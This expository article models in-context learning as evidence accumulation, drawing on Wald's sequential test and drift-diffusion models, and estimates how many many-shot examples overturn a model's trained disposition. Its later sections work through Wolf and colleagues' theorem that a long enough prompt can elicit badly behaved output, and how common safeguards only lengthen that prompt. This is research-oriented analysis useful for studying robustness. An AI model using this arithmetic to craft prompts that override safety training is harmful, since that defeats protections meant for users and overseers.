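# Evidence accumulation to threshold as a model of when context overrides training

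## What are sequential tests, drift-diffusion models and in-context learning?

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training shapes the model's default behaviour by adjusting the numerical weights inside the network, but the text of a prompt can override that behaviour without changing the weights. One account of how this happens, drawn from statistics, is that each example in the prompt adds a little evidence for a new behaviour, and the model switches once the total crosses a threshold. The mathematics dates from the Second World War, and psychologists and neuroscientists have long used it to describe how people and animals make simple choices.

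In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed statements to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and asked whether it would say such a thing, "Yes" or "No". One set of 1,000 statements concerned the belief that life has no meaning. By default, the model answers "No" to statements that affirm this belief. The researchers then preceded the question with other statements from the set, each paired with the answer that someone who held the belief would give. That answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so repeating a single word would not be enough. With few examples, the model still answers "No" to a statement that affirms the belief. As the number of examples grows, the probability of "Yes" rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, all within 128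 examples.

*In-context learning* is this kind of change in a model's behaviour, which comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A *shot* is one worked example in the prompt, N is the number of shots, and "many-shot" prompts contain dozens or hundreds of them. A *trained disposition* is a way of answering that training has made the model's default, such as the "No" above, refusing a dangerous request, or labelling a happy sentence "positive".

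### Log-odds and evidence

The theory uses log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a hypothesis with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero when the hypothesis and its rival are equally probable, +2.94 when p is 95%, −2.94 when p is 5%, and about −6.9 when p is one in a thousand.

The advantage of this scale is that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of an observation, turns into addition:

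new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [P(observation if H1 is true) / P(observation if H0 is true)]

Here H1 and H0 are the two rival hypotheses. The last term, the log-likelihood ratio, is what this field calls "evidence". An observation twice as probable under H1 as under H0 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, while one equally probable under both adds nothing.

If every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It rises from 0.7% to 4.7% as the log-odds go from −5 to −3, but from 27% to 73% as they go from −1 to +1. So a sudden jump in behaviour does not require a sudden event inside the model, because a steady climb in log-odds looks abrupt when plotted as probabilities.

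### Wald's sequential test

In a classical test, the statistician fixes the number of observations beforehand, collects them all, computes one likelihood ratio and decides. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the statistician look at the data after every observation and stop once the evidence is clear enough. George Barnard developed the theory independently in the same years, and Alan Turing's group used the procedure in breaking the German Enigma cipher.

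1. State two hypotheses, H0 and H1, each of which gives a definite probability to every possible observation.
2. Choose the tolerable error rates: α, the chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true, and β, the chance of accepting H0 when H1 is true.
3. Set an upper bound at ln((1−β)/α) and a lower bound at ln(β/(1−α)).
4. Start a running sum at zero, and after each observation add its log-likelihood ratio.
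5. If the sum reaches the upper bound, stop and accept H1. If it reaches the lower bound, stop and accept H0. Otherwise take another observation.

Each of these levels is a *stopping bound*. The test ends when the sum reaches one, and later evidence cannot change the verdict.

*Sequential probability ratio test*, Bennett Eisenberg's article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives a short justification for the third step. If the upper bound is ln B, any run of observations that ends there is at least B times as probable under H1 as under H0. The probabilities of all such runs add up to 1−β under H1 and α under H0, so 1−β is at least B times α. If the running sum always lands exactly on the bound, 1−β equals B times α, so B is (1−β)/α. Usually the last observation carries the running sum a little past the bound, which statisticians call overshoot, and the formula is then a close approximation.

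Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% of the time (H1) or 40% of the time (H0), and we accept a 5% error rate in each direction. The bounds are ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, about 2.94, and −2.94. A head is 1.5 times as probable under H1 as under H0, so it raises the summed log-likelihood ratio by ln 1.5 = 0.405. A tail lowers it by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Seven steps of 0.405 make 2.84, just short of the bound, so the test stops when one side leads by 8.

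*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives exact solutions for tests whose steps are all the same size. For the coin, the chance of a wrong decision is 1/(1 + 1.5⁸), or 3.8%. This is below the permitted 5% because the test stops at a lead of 8, slightly above the bound of 7.26. The expected length follows from Wald's identity, by which the average final sum equals the average number of observations times the average step. With a 60% coin, the lead grows by an average of 0.2 per toss. When the test ends, the lead is +8 in 96.2% of cases and −8 in 3.8%, an average of 7.4, so the expected length is 7.4/0.2, or 37 tosses. If one ignores overshoot and assumes that the test stops at a lead of exactly 7.26, with errors of exactly 5%, the answer is 33.

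A fixed-length test that tosses the coin a set number of times and goes with the majority needs roughly 75 tosses to match the 3.8% error rate. The sequential test needs about half as many, which is a typical saving. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, sequential tests reduce the number of observations by 50% or more in many cases.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs, on average, no more observations than any other test whose two error rates are no higher, whether H0 or H1 is true. The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong, since one might have hoped to shorten the test under one hypothesis by lengthening it under the other.

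The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that both hypotheses be simple, meaning that each specifies the distribution completely. "Heads 60% of the time" is simple, but "heads more than half the time" isn't, because it leaves the exact probability open. The guarantee also applies only when one of the two hypotheses is true. A fair coin, which fits neither, would keep the test above running for 64 tosses on average, and in some problems the sequential test takes longer than a fixed-length test when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. When observations depend on one another, the inequalities that link the bounds to the error rates still hold, but the formulas for the expected length do not.

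### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists turned Wald's test, which prescribes how to decide, into a description of how people do decide. In a typical experiment, a person sees a stimulus and gives one of two answers, and the experimenter records both the answer and the time it took. The drift-diffusion model explains the two together. In the model, a running total of evidence starts between two bounds and drifts towards one of them on average, but it fluctuates because the evidence is noisy. The person responds when the total reaches either bound. In a short time dt, the total changes by v·dt plus a random amount with standard deviation s√dt, where v is the drift and s is the noise.

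Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018) match the main parameters to Wald's quantities in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*. The table uses their mapping and adds the noise and the non-decision time.

| Drift-diffusion model | What it represents | Counterpart in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A leaning towards one answer before any evidence | Prior log-odds |
| Drift | Average evidence per unit of time | Average log-likelihood ratio per observation |
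| Noise | Variation in the evidence from moment to moment | Variation in the log-likelihood ratio between observations |
| Bounds | The evidence that a response requires | The two stopping bounds |
| Non-decision time | Time spent on perceiving and moving | None |

*The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions* (Bitzer and Kiebel, 2015) derives the drift-diffusion model from a sum of log-likelihood ratios. In a simplified version of the argument, each sensory sample x comes from a bell curve with variance σ², centred on +1 if the correct answer is "right" and on −1 if it is "left". The log-likelihood ratio for one sample is 2x/σ². Adding up these terms gives a random walk with normally distributed steps, which is the drift-diffusion model in discrete time. The drift is 2/σ² per sample, so the total moves more slowly on average when the samples are noisier.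 A low drift can therefore mean that the evidence is weak or that the decision maker treats it as unreliable.

If the model starts midway between bounds at +h and −h, its error rate is 1/(1 + exp(2vh/s²)) and its mean decision time is (h/v)·tanh(vh/s²). For the coin, with a drift v of 0.081 per toss, a variance s² of 0.158 and a bound h of 2.94, these formulas give 4.6% errors and 33 tosses. This is close to the coin's result without overshoot, as expected, because a continuous path cannot jump over a bound. The formulas also show the trade-off between speed and accuracy, since wider bounds reduce errors but lengthen decisions.

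Wald's test entered psychology before the drift-diffusion model took its modern form. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces random-walk accounts of human reaction times to work by Mervyn Stone in 1960 and Donald Laming in 1968. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these accounts predicted that errors take exactly as long as correct answers, which is rarely true in real data. Roger Ratcliff fixed this in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Trials with low drift are slow and produce a disproportionate share of the errors, so errors are slower on average than correct answers. Ratcliff's theory was about recognition memory. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* recounts that it had one diffusion process for every item in memory, all running in parallel. A single match was enough for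 a "yes", but a "no" required every comparison to fail. Later users mostly dropped the parallel comparisons and kept a single diffusion process.

Reaction-time data do not determine the scale of the evidence in a drift-diffusion model. Doubling the drift, the noise and the bounds together changes nothing that an experimenter can observe, so researchers set one of the three to an arbitrary constant. A language model's probabilities, however, can be read directly, and log-odds computed from them have a natural unit.

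Neuroscientists adopted the model because they found neurons whose activity resembles its running total. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, review experiments in which monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction with an eye movement. Neurons in the middle temporal area, which respond to motion, fire at a nearly constant rate while the dots move, as expected if they provide the momentary evidence. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which lies between vision and the control of the eyes, firing climbs gradually. It climbs faster when more dots move together, and reaches about the same level some 70 milliseconds before the eyes move, whether the decision was quick or slow. Electrical stimulation also suggested that the two areas have these separate roles. Stimulating the motion neurons altered choices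 and reaction times much as extra motion would, which fits a change in drift. Stimulating LIP had smaller effects, consistent in size with a single shift of the total towards a bound.

Gold and Shadlen say that nobody knew where the brain computes the sum or how it applies the bound. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* describes later recordings from 207 LIP neurons, which again found activity that ramps with the accumulated evidence. However, Howard and colleagues cite work showing that decisions do not require LIP, so activity that tracks a running total is weak evidence that the decision depends on that activity.

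### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Applying these ideas to prompts requires a reason to treat an example in a prompt as an observation and a behaviour as a hypothesis. Xie, Liang and colleagues gave one in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

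Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it specifically to name nationalities. They trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. Biographies, recipes and court judgments each follow their own pattern, which they call a latent concept. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the pattern from the opening lines. At the end of a prompt, it likewise infers the concept that the examples share, which here links a name to a nationality.

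The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by the probability of each concept given the prompt. The proof compares a rival concept θ with the concept θ* that generated the examples. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to θ* is its prior weight times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially and θ* dominates the average. The exponent n·r is the same running sum used in Wald's test.

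Prompts do not look like training documents, which makes the right concept harder to find. A biography may go from "German" to an occupation, whereas the prompt goes on to the next example, which begins with "Mahatma Gandhi". The examples are also not independent under the training distribution, which ties each piece of text to what came before. Xie and colleagues assume that separators, such as line breaks, make the examples nearly independent, with a bounded error for each one. Their central condition is that the information in one example must outweigh the error from these unnatural joins. Longer examples make the right concept easier to find because they carry more information while the error stays about the same.

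The result is a proof about an idealised model, in which the network has learned its training distribution perfectly, documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (a simple kind of random text generator), and the right concept is among those the network has learned. The proof applies in the limit of many examples, so it establishes which concept eventually dominates but not how many examples that takes. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on synthetic text, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The order of the examples also affected accuracy. A sum of independent terms is the same in any order, so this suggests that the simplest version of the theory leaves something out.

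Later work made the idea more usable by shrinking the set of hypotheses. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) treats a prompt as a problem of choosing among a few candidate models of the data, and suggests that in-context learning may involve sudden changes of phase. Bigelow and colleagues reduce the choice to two concepts, the target persona and everything else:

log-odds of the target = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the examples

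The prior log-odds are the *starting point*, b, which is negative for any behaviour that training has suppressed. The second term grows with the number of examples at a speed set by the *evidence rate*, γ, the counterpart of drift. Bigelow and colleagues found that the total evidence grows as γN^(1−d), more slowly than the γN expected if every example counted equally. The *discount exponent*, d, measures how strongly later examples count for less. The *crossover point*, N*, is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero and the new behaviour becomes the more probable one. The equation has no counterpart to Wald's stopping bounds, so the sum keeps changing as long as the prompt supplies examples.

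## What could a threshold mean in a model that does not choose when to stop?

In Wald's test, the data determine when sampling ends. In a many-shot experiment, the researcher picks N, writes a prompt with N examples and measures the probability of each answer. The model has no control over how many examples it gets. A learning curve from 0 to 128 examples therefore combines the results of separate fixed-length tests, and a change in behaviour along the curve does not show that anything inside the model works like a stopping rule.

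### Free response and interrogation

Psychologists run two-choice experiments in both ways. Bogacz and colleagues call it *free response* when participants answer as soon as they are ready, and *interrogation* when the experimenter fixes the length of the stimulus and demands an answer at the end. Wald's test is the optimal procedure for free response. The best procedure for interrogation is an older one, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the observations and chooses H1 if the total is above zero and H0 if it is below. If the two hypotheses are equally probable to begin with, no other rule makes fewer errors with the same number of observations. If they are not, the prior log-odds are added to the total and the threshold stays at zero.

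A fixed length reduces accuracy. In a drift-diffusion model without bounds, the error rate after time T is Φ(−v√T/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 60/40 coin, this gives an error rate of 12% after 33 tosses. A sequential test of the same average length has an error rate of 5%, because it stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is not.

A many-shot experiment uses an interrogation design, in which the experimenter decides when the model answers, so an ideal statistician in the model's place would not need stopping bounds. Small networks can learn something close to the fixed-length rule. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers, which are small versions of the networks behind large language models. Each prompt contained labelled samples from two bell-curve distributions, and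 the network had to identify which distribution had produced a new sample. When the distributions differed in their spread, the network was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a calculation that used the exact likelihood ratio. When they differed in their means, the figures were 78% and 85%. The threshold in these tasks was always zero, and Chaudhry and Gadkari leave Wald-style sequential tests to future work. Language models can also be tested with free response, where the model chooses when to answer. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) let models answer early in some letter-counting games and made them wait for the last letter in others.

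Interrogation fixes when the answer is given, but the decision can come earlier. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) showed this in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, using two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. The display lasted a random 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, and the monkeys had to wait for a signal before answering. Up to about 420 milliseconds, their sensitivity grew with the square root of viewing time, as expected if they added up all the evidence. After that, it grew more slowly than this. One explanation was that early evidence leaks away, so late evidence should count most. The other was that the monkey ignores the display once the accumulated evidence reaches a hidden bound, so early evidence should count most.

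To decide between them, the researchers showed one monkey a faint 200-millisecond pulse of extra motion at a random point in each trial. In trials of 700 milliseconds or more, early pulses shifted its choices. Pulses in the later half had no measurable effect, apparently because the monkey had already decided and was waiting for the signal.

So a language model could still have a bound even though a researcher sets N. A transformer's activity at each position in the prompt depends only on the text up to that point. In principle, an internal state set at the 40th example could carry forward and make the network disregard the 41st.

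### Three readings of "threshold"

Under the *graded-belief* reading, there is no threshold, even at the crossover point N*. The examples give the new behaviour some log-odds, L, and the software draws an answer at random with the corresponding probability.

Under the *crossover* reading, the log-odds are the same but the software always picks the most probable token (the unit of text that a model predicts, often a word), so the answer flips as soon as L passes zero. This switch comes from the method of picking answers. If the software draws answers at random instead, it can make the switch as sharp as one likes by lowering a setting called temperature, which divides the log-odds before the draw. At L = 0.5, the new answer appears 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 99% of the time at temperature 0.1.

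The *stopping-bound* reading is a claim about the network itself, that later examples have no effect once the total reaches a certain level. It also needs a rule for prompts that end before the total reaches that level. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence*, a study of monkeys, uses the natural rule, in which the sign of the total when the evidence ends determines the choice. A model might instead keep to its trained disposition until the total reaches the upper bound.

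Bigelow and colleagues' equation has no stopping bound and describes a graded belief. Anyone who always chooses the likelier answer will switch at the crossover point, where both answers are equally likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how the readings differ. The log-odds of the new behaviour start at −2. Each example of the new behaviour adds 0.5, and each example of the old one subtracts 0.5. The bounds, if there are any, are at +3 and −3. Ten examples of the new behaviour bring the total to +3, a probability of 95%. If ten examples of the old behaviour follow, a plain sum returns to −2, or 12%, but with bounds the total stays at +3 and the new behaviour persists. If the order is reversed, the plain sum still ends at −2, but with bounds the result is the opposite, because the first two examples of the old behaviour take the total to −3, where it stays, and the ten examples of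 the new behaviour have no effect.

| | Graded belief | Crossover | Stopping bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late contrary evidence | Lowers the log-odds as much as early evidence would | Reverses the answer once the log-odds fall below zero | Has no effect after the bound |
| Order of examples | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Early examples count for more |
| Repeated samples from one prompt | Mixed, in proportion to the probability | Always the same | Always the same after the bound |
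| Switching points across prompts | None is fixed: sampled answers go back and forth near N* | One or more for each list of examples, since the answer can switch back | Scattered, with no return after the bound |

If every example supports the new behaviour, as in the usual many-shot experiment, a bound may have no observable effect. In the invented case, the total passes zero after four examples and reaches the bound after ten. If the sign of the total decides the answer when no bound has been reached, the answer flips after four examples whether or not there is a bound at ten. Such an experiment establishes only that the trained disposition did not start out locked, since a total that began at the lower bound could never climb.

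A monkey that sees the same dots twice may decide differently because its neurons are noisy. But a language model computes essentially the same probabilities each time it processes the same prompt, and randomness enters only when the software draws the answer. Differences in switching points must therefore come from differences in the prompts' examples, the order of those examples, or the question that follows.

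The shape of that scatter does little to distinguish a crossover from a bound. Suppose that the examples add 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the total starts 5 below the critical level. The total first reaches that level after 20 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, whether the level is a crossover at zero or a stopping bound. With a crossover, each further example has a 31% chance of lowering the total, so some prompts slip back to the old answer, which a stopping bound would prevent.

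### Effects that resemble a bound

Order effects are weaker evidence for a bound than the table suggests. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, reviews models in which other mechanisms produce them. If an accumulator's total grows faster as it gets larger, early evidence has more weight even without a stopping rule. Late evidence has more weight if the total leaks away over time, or if a ceiling caps it without ending the process. The effects of a leak and a stopping bound can also cancel, leaving early and late evidence with similar weight.

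Language models have their own sources of order effects. Shuffling the examples often changes a transformer's probabilities, and Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace this to the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's small networks, however, removing the positional encoding barely changed accuracy on the difference-in-means task.

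A failure of exact Bayesian updating doesn't point to a bound either. When a Bayesian forecaster's own predictions are fed back to it as new data, its forecast should not drift on average. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested it on sequences of simulated coin flips. Most models satisfied it over short continuations and violated it over longer ones. But a model that stopped updating at a bound could pass this test, because its forecast would no longer drift.

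The discount exponent d causes a further ambiguity because it can be applied in two ways. If each example's weight depends on its place in the list, early examples can outweigh later ones, as they would with a bound. With d = 0.5, for instance, 16 examples of the new behaviour contribute 4γ, and 16 examples of the old behaviour after them remove only 1.66γ. Bigelow and colleagues instead shrink the whole total by a factor that depends on the number of examples, N, so 16 examples of each behaviour cancel in any order. Both versions give γN^(1−d) when all the examples point the same way, as they did in that study.

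Finally, probabilities flatten out near 100%, which looks like a bound on a plot of probabilities. A contrary example that lowers the log-odds from +6 to +5.5 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

### Why an averaged curve cannot separate the readings

Suppose the log-odds of the new behaviour start at −4 on every prompt and rise by 0.1 per example. Its probability is then 12% at 20 examples, 27% at 30, 50% at 40, 73% at 50 and 88% at 60. Now suppose instead that the probability on each of 1,000 prompts jumps from 0 to 100% at a single example, and that the position of the jump varies across prompts. If 119 prompts have switched by the 20th example, 269 by the 30th, 500 by the 40th, 731 by the 50th and 881 by the 60th, the average follows the same smooth curve, although no prompt ever has an intermediate probability.

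The match is exact at every N if the switching points follow a logistic distribution centred on 40, with a standard deviation of 18. Any other curve that rises from 0 to 100% also describes the share of prompts that have switched by each N, for some distribution of switching points. Even a perfect fit to the average therefore does not show which kind of change produced it.

Averaging across prompts can also distort the estimated evidence rate. Suppose the model's response to every prompt changes gradually, at a rate of 0.2 per example, but N* varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 16 examples. The average curve then lies within three percentage points of the curve for a rate of 0.1, so a researcher who fitted the average would report half the true rate.

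Psychologists studying animals objected to group averages as early as the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience. Krechevsky insisted then that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying "the actual individual as an individual". William Estes raised the same objection in the 1950s, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites his warning that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same mean. That paper applies the warning to people who learn to sort objects by a rule. They may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the group average combines people who have already found it with people who are still looking.

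The warning applies to the belief-dynamics equation, since Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages and report that it describes averages better than it describes the raw data. Their result is good evidence about the mean curve, but it does not establish how the model responds to individual prompts.

### Data that would separate them

With language models the remedy is easy, because the researcher can read the probability on each prompt directly. In the example above, at 40 examples, every prompt would be at 50% if the change were gradual, but half would be at 0% and half at 100% if it were sudden. The researcher should keep the final question fixed and lengthen one list of examples a step at a time, because drawing a new list for every N would mix the effect of one more example with the differences between lists.

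Some commercial models return only text, but repeated samples can stand in for probabilities. At 40 examples, two answers to the same prompt agree half the time if the change is gradual and always if it is sudden. Another test, from the psychology of learning, examines a learner's success rate before the last error. The rate should stay flat if learning is all-or-none and rise if it is gradual. *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* applied tests of this kind to seven experiments with children, adults and rats. The results largely supported all-or-none learning, but some of the curves were not flat before the last error. For a language model, an "error" would be a return to the trained disposition as the list of examples grows.

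These measurements distinguish gradual from sudden change, but a sudden change could still be a crossover if the software always picks the likelier answer. To detect a bound, the researcher has to add contrary examples after the switch and measure their effect in log-odds. Since nobody knows where a bound would lie, the contrary example should follow runs of different lengths, say 5 and 50 examples of the new behaviour. A plain sum predicts the same drop in log-odds after both runs. With a discount exponent of 0.5, the drop after 50 is about a third of the drop after 5, whichever version of the discount is right. If a bound lies between the two, the log-odds drop after 5 but not after 50.

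## How many examples should it take to overturn a trained disposition?

Bayes' rule yields a number of examples once two things are known: how improbable the new behaviour is before the first example, and how fast the examples raise its log-odds. The starting point b supplies the first. For the second, Bigelow and colleagues borrow a rule from research on how people learn concepts. Each example whose answer conflicts with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In their prompts every answer fits the new behaviour, so its log-likelihood stays at zero while that of the old behaviour falls in proportion to N. The evidence for the new behaviour would then be γN. With the discount for later examples, it is γN^(1−d), and Bayes' rule gives

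log-odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−d)

The sigmoid function turns log-odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + γN^(1−d))))

At the crossover point the log-odds are zero, so γN*^(1−d) = −b. Solving for N* gives

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d))

Bigelow and colleagues' version has an extra term for activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to the network's internal activity. They write α instead of d, and one of their equations has the opposite signs because it uses a reversed sigmoid.

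### A worked case

Suppose a model gives the new behaviour a probability of 0.25% before any examples. The log-odds, b, are then ln(0.0025/0.9975), or about −6. Let γ be 0.5. N^(1−d) equals 1 when N is 1, so γ is the evidence from the first example. That example multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, and raises the probability from 0.25% to 0.41%.

If every example counts equally (d = 0), 12 examples supply the 6 units of evidence needed to reach even odds. If d is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. It is 0.5 after one example, 1 after four, 2 after 16 and 4 after 64. It reaches 6 only after 144 examples, the last of which adds 0.02.

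| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability reaches 10% | 8 examples | 58 examples |
| Probability reaches 50% (N*) | 12 | 144 |
| Probability reaches 90% | 16 | 269 |
| N* if the behaviour starts ten times rarer | 17 | 276 |
| N* if γ is 1 instead of 0.5 | 6 | 36 |

The discount delays the change and makes it more gradual. Near the crossover, one more example raises the probability by about 12 percentage points if d is 0, but by only half a point if d is 0.5. The discounted curve is also lopsided, taking 86 examples to rise from 10% to 50% and another 125 to reach 90%.

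Making the behaviour ten times rarer lowers b by ln 10, or 2.3. Without a discount on later examples, overturning the disposition then takes 4.6 more examples, however rare the behaviour already is. With d = 0.5, the first tenfold reduction adds 132 examples and the second adds 174. Training that makes a behaviour rarer therefore gives much more protection if later examples count for less.

In tasks with more than two possible answers, the new answer can become the most probable one well before N*, because the log-odds compare it with all the others combined.

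### Why later examples might count for less

Bigelow and colleagues derive the discount from an observation in earlier studies, not from Bayes' rule. Those studies found that the negative log-probability a model assigns to the nth example's answer falls roughly as a power law, A/n^d, towards a floor. Summing A/n^d over the first N examples gives approximately AN^(1−d)/(1−d). Bigelow and colleagues divide this sum by N, the total if every example counted equally, and scale down the evidence by the resulting ratio. The total evidence is then γN^(1−d), where γ = A/(1−d).

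This derivation assumes the power law, so it can't explain why later examples count for less. It also fits awkwardly with its own result, because if the log-odds are b + γN^(1−d), the surprise eventually shrinks like exp(−γN^(1−d)), which is faster than any power law. It seems safer to read the discount as a description. Bigelow and colleagues estimate d from the data anyway, along with b and γ.

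They took the form of the discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which used it to describe training rather than prompts. Wurgaft's team trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting draws from particular urns of balls. A network could memorise those urns or learn a general method that works for any urn. In the team's equation, the log-odds of memorising start low, because memorising is the more complex strategy, and rise with the number of training steps raised to the power 1−d. The exponent reflects the power law by which a network's loss falls as its training data grow. Wurgaft's team also fitted d and γ to the networks' outputs. Applying the formula to examples in a prompt instead of training steps is an analogy that only measurements can justify.

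The most natural explanation for a discount is redundancy, since the 50th statement that life has no meaning adds little to the first 49. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, attribute the discount to correlated observations. A related problem arises when AI systems forecast events from search results. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), multiplying the likelihood ratios of dependent observations counts some of the evidence twice, and raising each ratio to a power below 1 can correct for this.

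However, a constant power of this kind multiplies every example's evidence by the same number, so it lowers γ but leaves the total proportional to N. For the total to grow more slowly than N, redundancy has to increase as the list gets longer, and the total may then level off below the threshold. Suppose each example is a noisy measurement, and the noise in any two examples has a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula, N such examples provide as much evidence as N/(1 + 0.1(N−1)) independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 9, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 10. In the worked case, the evidence would approach 5 and never reach the 6 required. A power law with d below 1 has no such ceiling, so the two accounts can give completely different predictions for long prompts even if they agree on short ones.

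*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) uses a different form, which multiplies the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient. With two hypotheses, this amounts to d = 0 and an adjustable γ. The choice of form matters because N* is very sensitive to d. In the worked case, N* is 63 if d is 0.4 and 499 if d is 0.6.

### A theorem about mixtures

An earlier argument reached the undiscounted formula from a different question: if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, can some prompt always bring it back? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that one can, under certain conditions. They give each sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model, before any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

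P = w·P₋ + (1−w)·P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w is the initial weight of P₋. The theorem has three conditions. (The paper writes α for w and γ for the score s below, which has nothing to do with the evidence rate.)

1. The initial weight w is greater than zero.
2. After any prompt at all, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most s, a negative number.
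3. The components stay distinguishable. Take texts of n sentences generated by P₋, and compare what P₋ and P₊ each predict for the next sentence. For every n, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is greater than a fixed positive number, β.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation when the first of the two hypotheses is true. So β is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, much like the drift in a drift-diffusion model.

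The theorem states that for any ε above zero, there is a text of

(1/β) · (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below s + ε.

The proof starts from the third condition, which says that texts of n sentences from P₋ have an average total log-likelihood ratio above βn. At least one text must therefore have a total above βn, making it more than e^(βn) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of P₋, initially w/(1−w), by this ratio. Wolf and colleagues then show that if the text is at least R times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, the whole model's average score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1−w)/(wR). Setting R to 4/(wε) makes the difference smaller than ε. Reaching that R takes ln(R)/β sentences, the length in the theorem.

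The logarithm appears because evidence multiplies the odds. If each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by e^β, a component with initial weight w needs about ln(1/w)/β sentences to draw level. In the worked case, where w is 0.0025 and β is 0.5, that is 12 sentences, the same as N* with d = 0. With ε at 0.1, the theorem gives a length of a little over 19 sentences. The first 12 bring the two components to equal weight, and the rest raise the weight of P₋ to about 97.5%. Even an initial weight of 10^−100 would delay the crossover only to about 460 sentences.

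The same arithmetic applies to some common safeguards. Well-behaved text placed before the prompt is evidence for P₊, and the prompt length needed to overcome it grows roughly in proportion to the length of that text. The model's well-behaved replies in a conversation have a similar effect. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt length needed, or between five and six in the worked case if n is 16.

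The theorem proves that a suitable text exists, but not that a typical one would work. To cover texts drawn at random from P₋, Wolf and colleagues need a further condition that limits how much the evidence varies, and the length needed for the guarantee at least doubles. These lengths are upper bounds, so a model that changes sooner does not contradict the theorem. The formula for N* is a stronger claim, because a model that changes either sooner or later than predicted would contradict it.

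Wolf and colleagues also relax the third condition by letting the evidence per sentence shrink towards zero as the text grows, provided that it stays above β/n^η for some η below 1. The total then grows as n^(1−η), the same form as the discounted evidence, with η in place of d. For an initial weight of 10^−100, a discount of 0.5 would raise the crossover from 460 sentences to about 212,000. Some length of text therefore still always suffices under the discount, but that length is no longer short.

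### How safe are the assumptions?

Assuming that one component of a model's distribution stays badly behaved after every prompt is more demanding than assuming that it starts with non-zero weight. Language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, and any probability distribution can be split into two parts mathematically. But a 0.25% chance of the new answer may not come from a component that stays badly behaved. It could be a background rate of stray answers that no example affects, in which case it gives no information about b.

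Kowalyshyn and colleagues allow for this by adding a floor, p₀, and a ceiling, q, to replace the limits of 0 and 100%. Their formula for N* is unchanged, but N* now marks the point where the probability is halfway between p₀ and q. With a floor of 0.25% and a ceiling of 40%, the probability at N* is 20%, and the new behaviour never becomes the more probable one.

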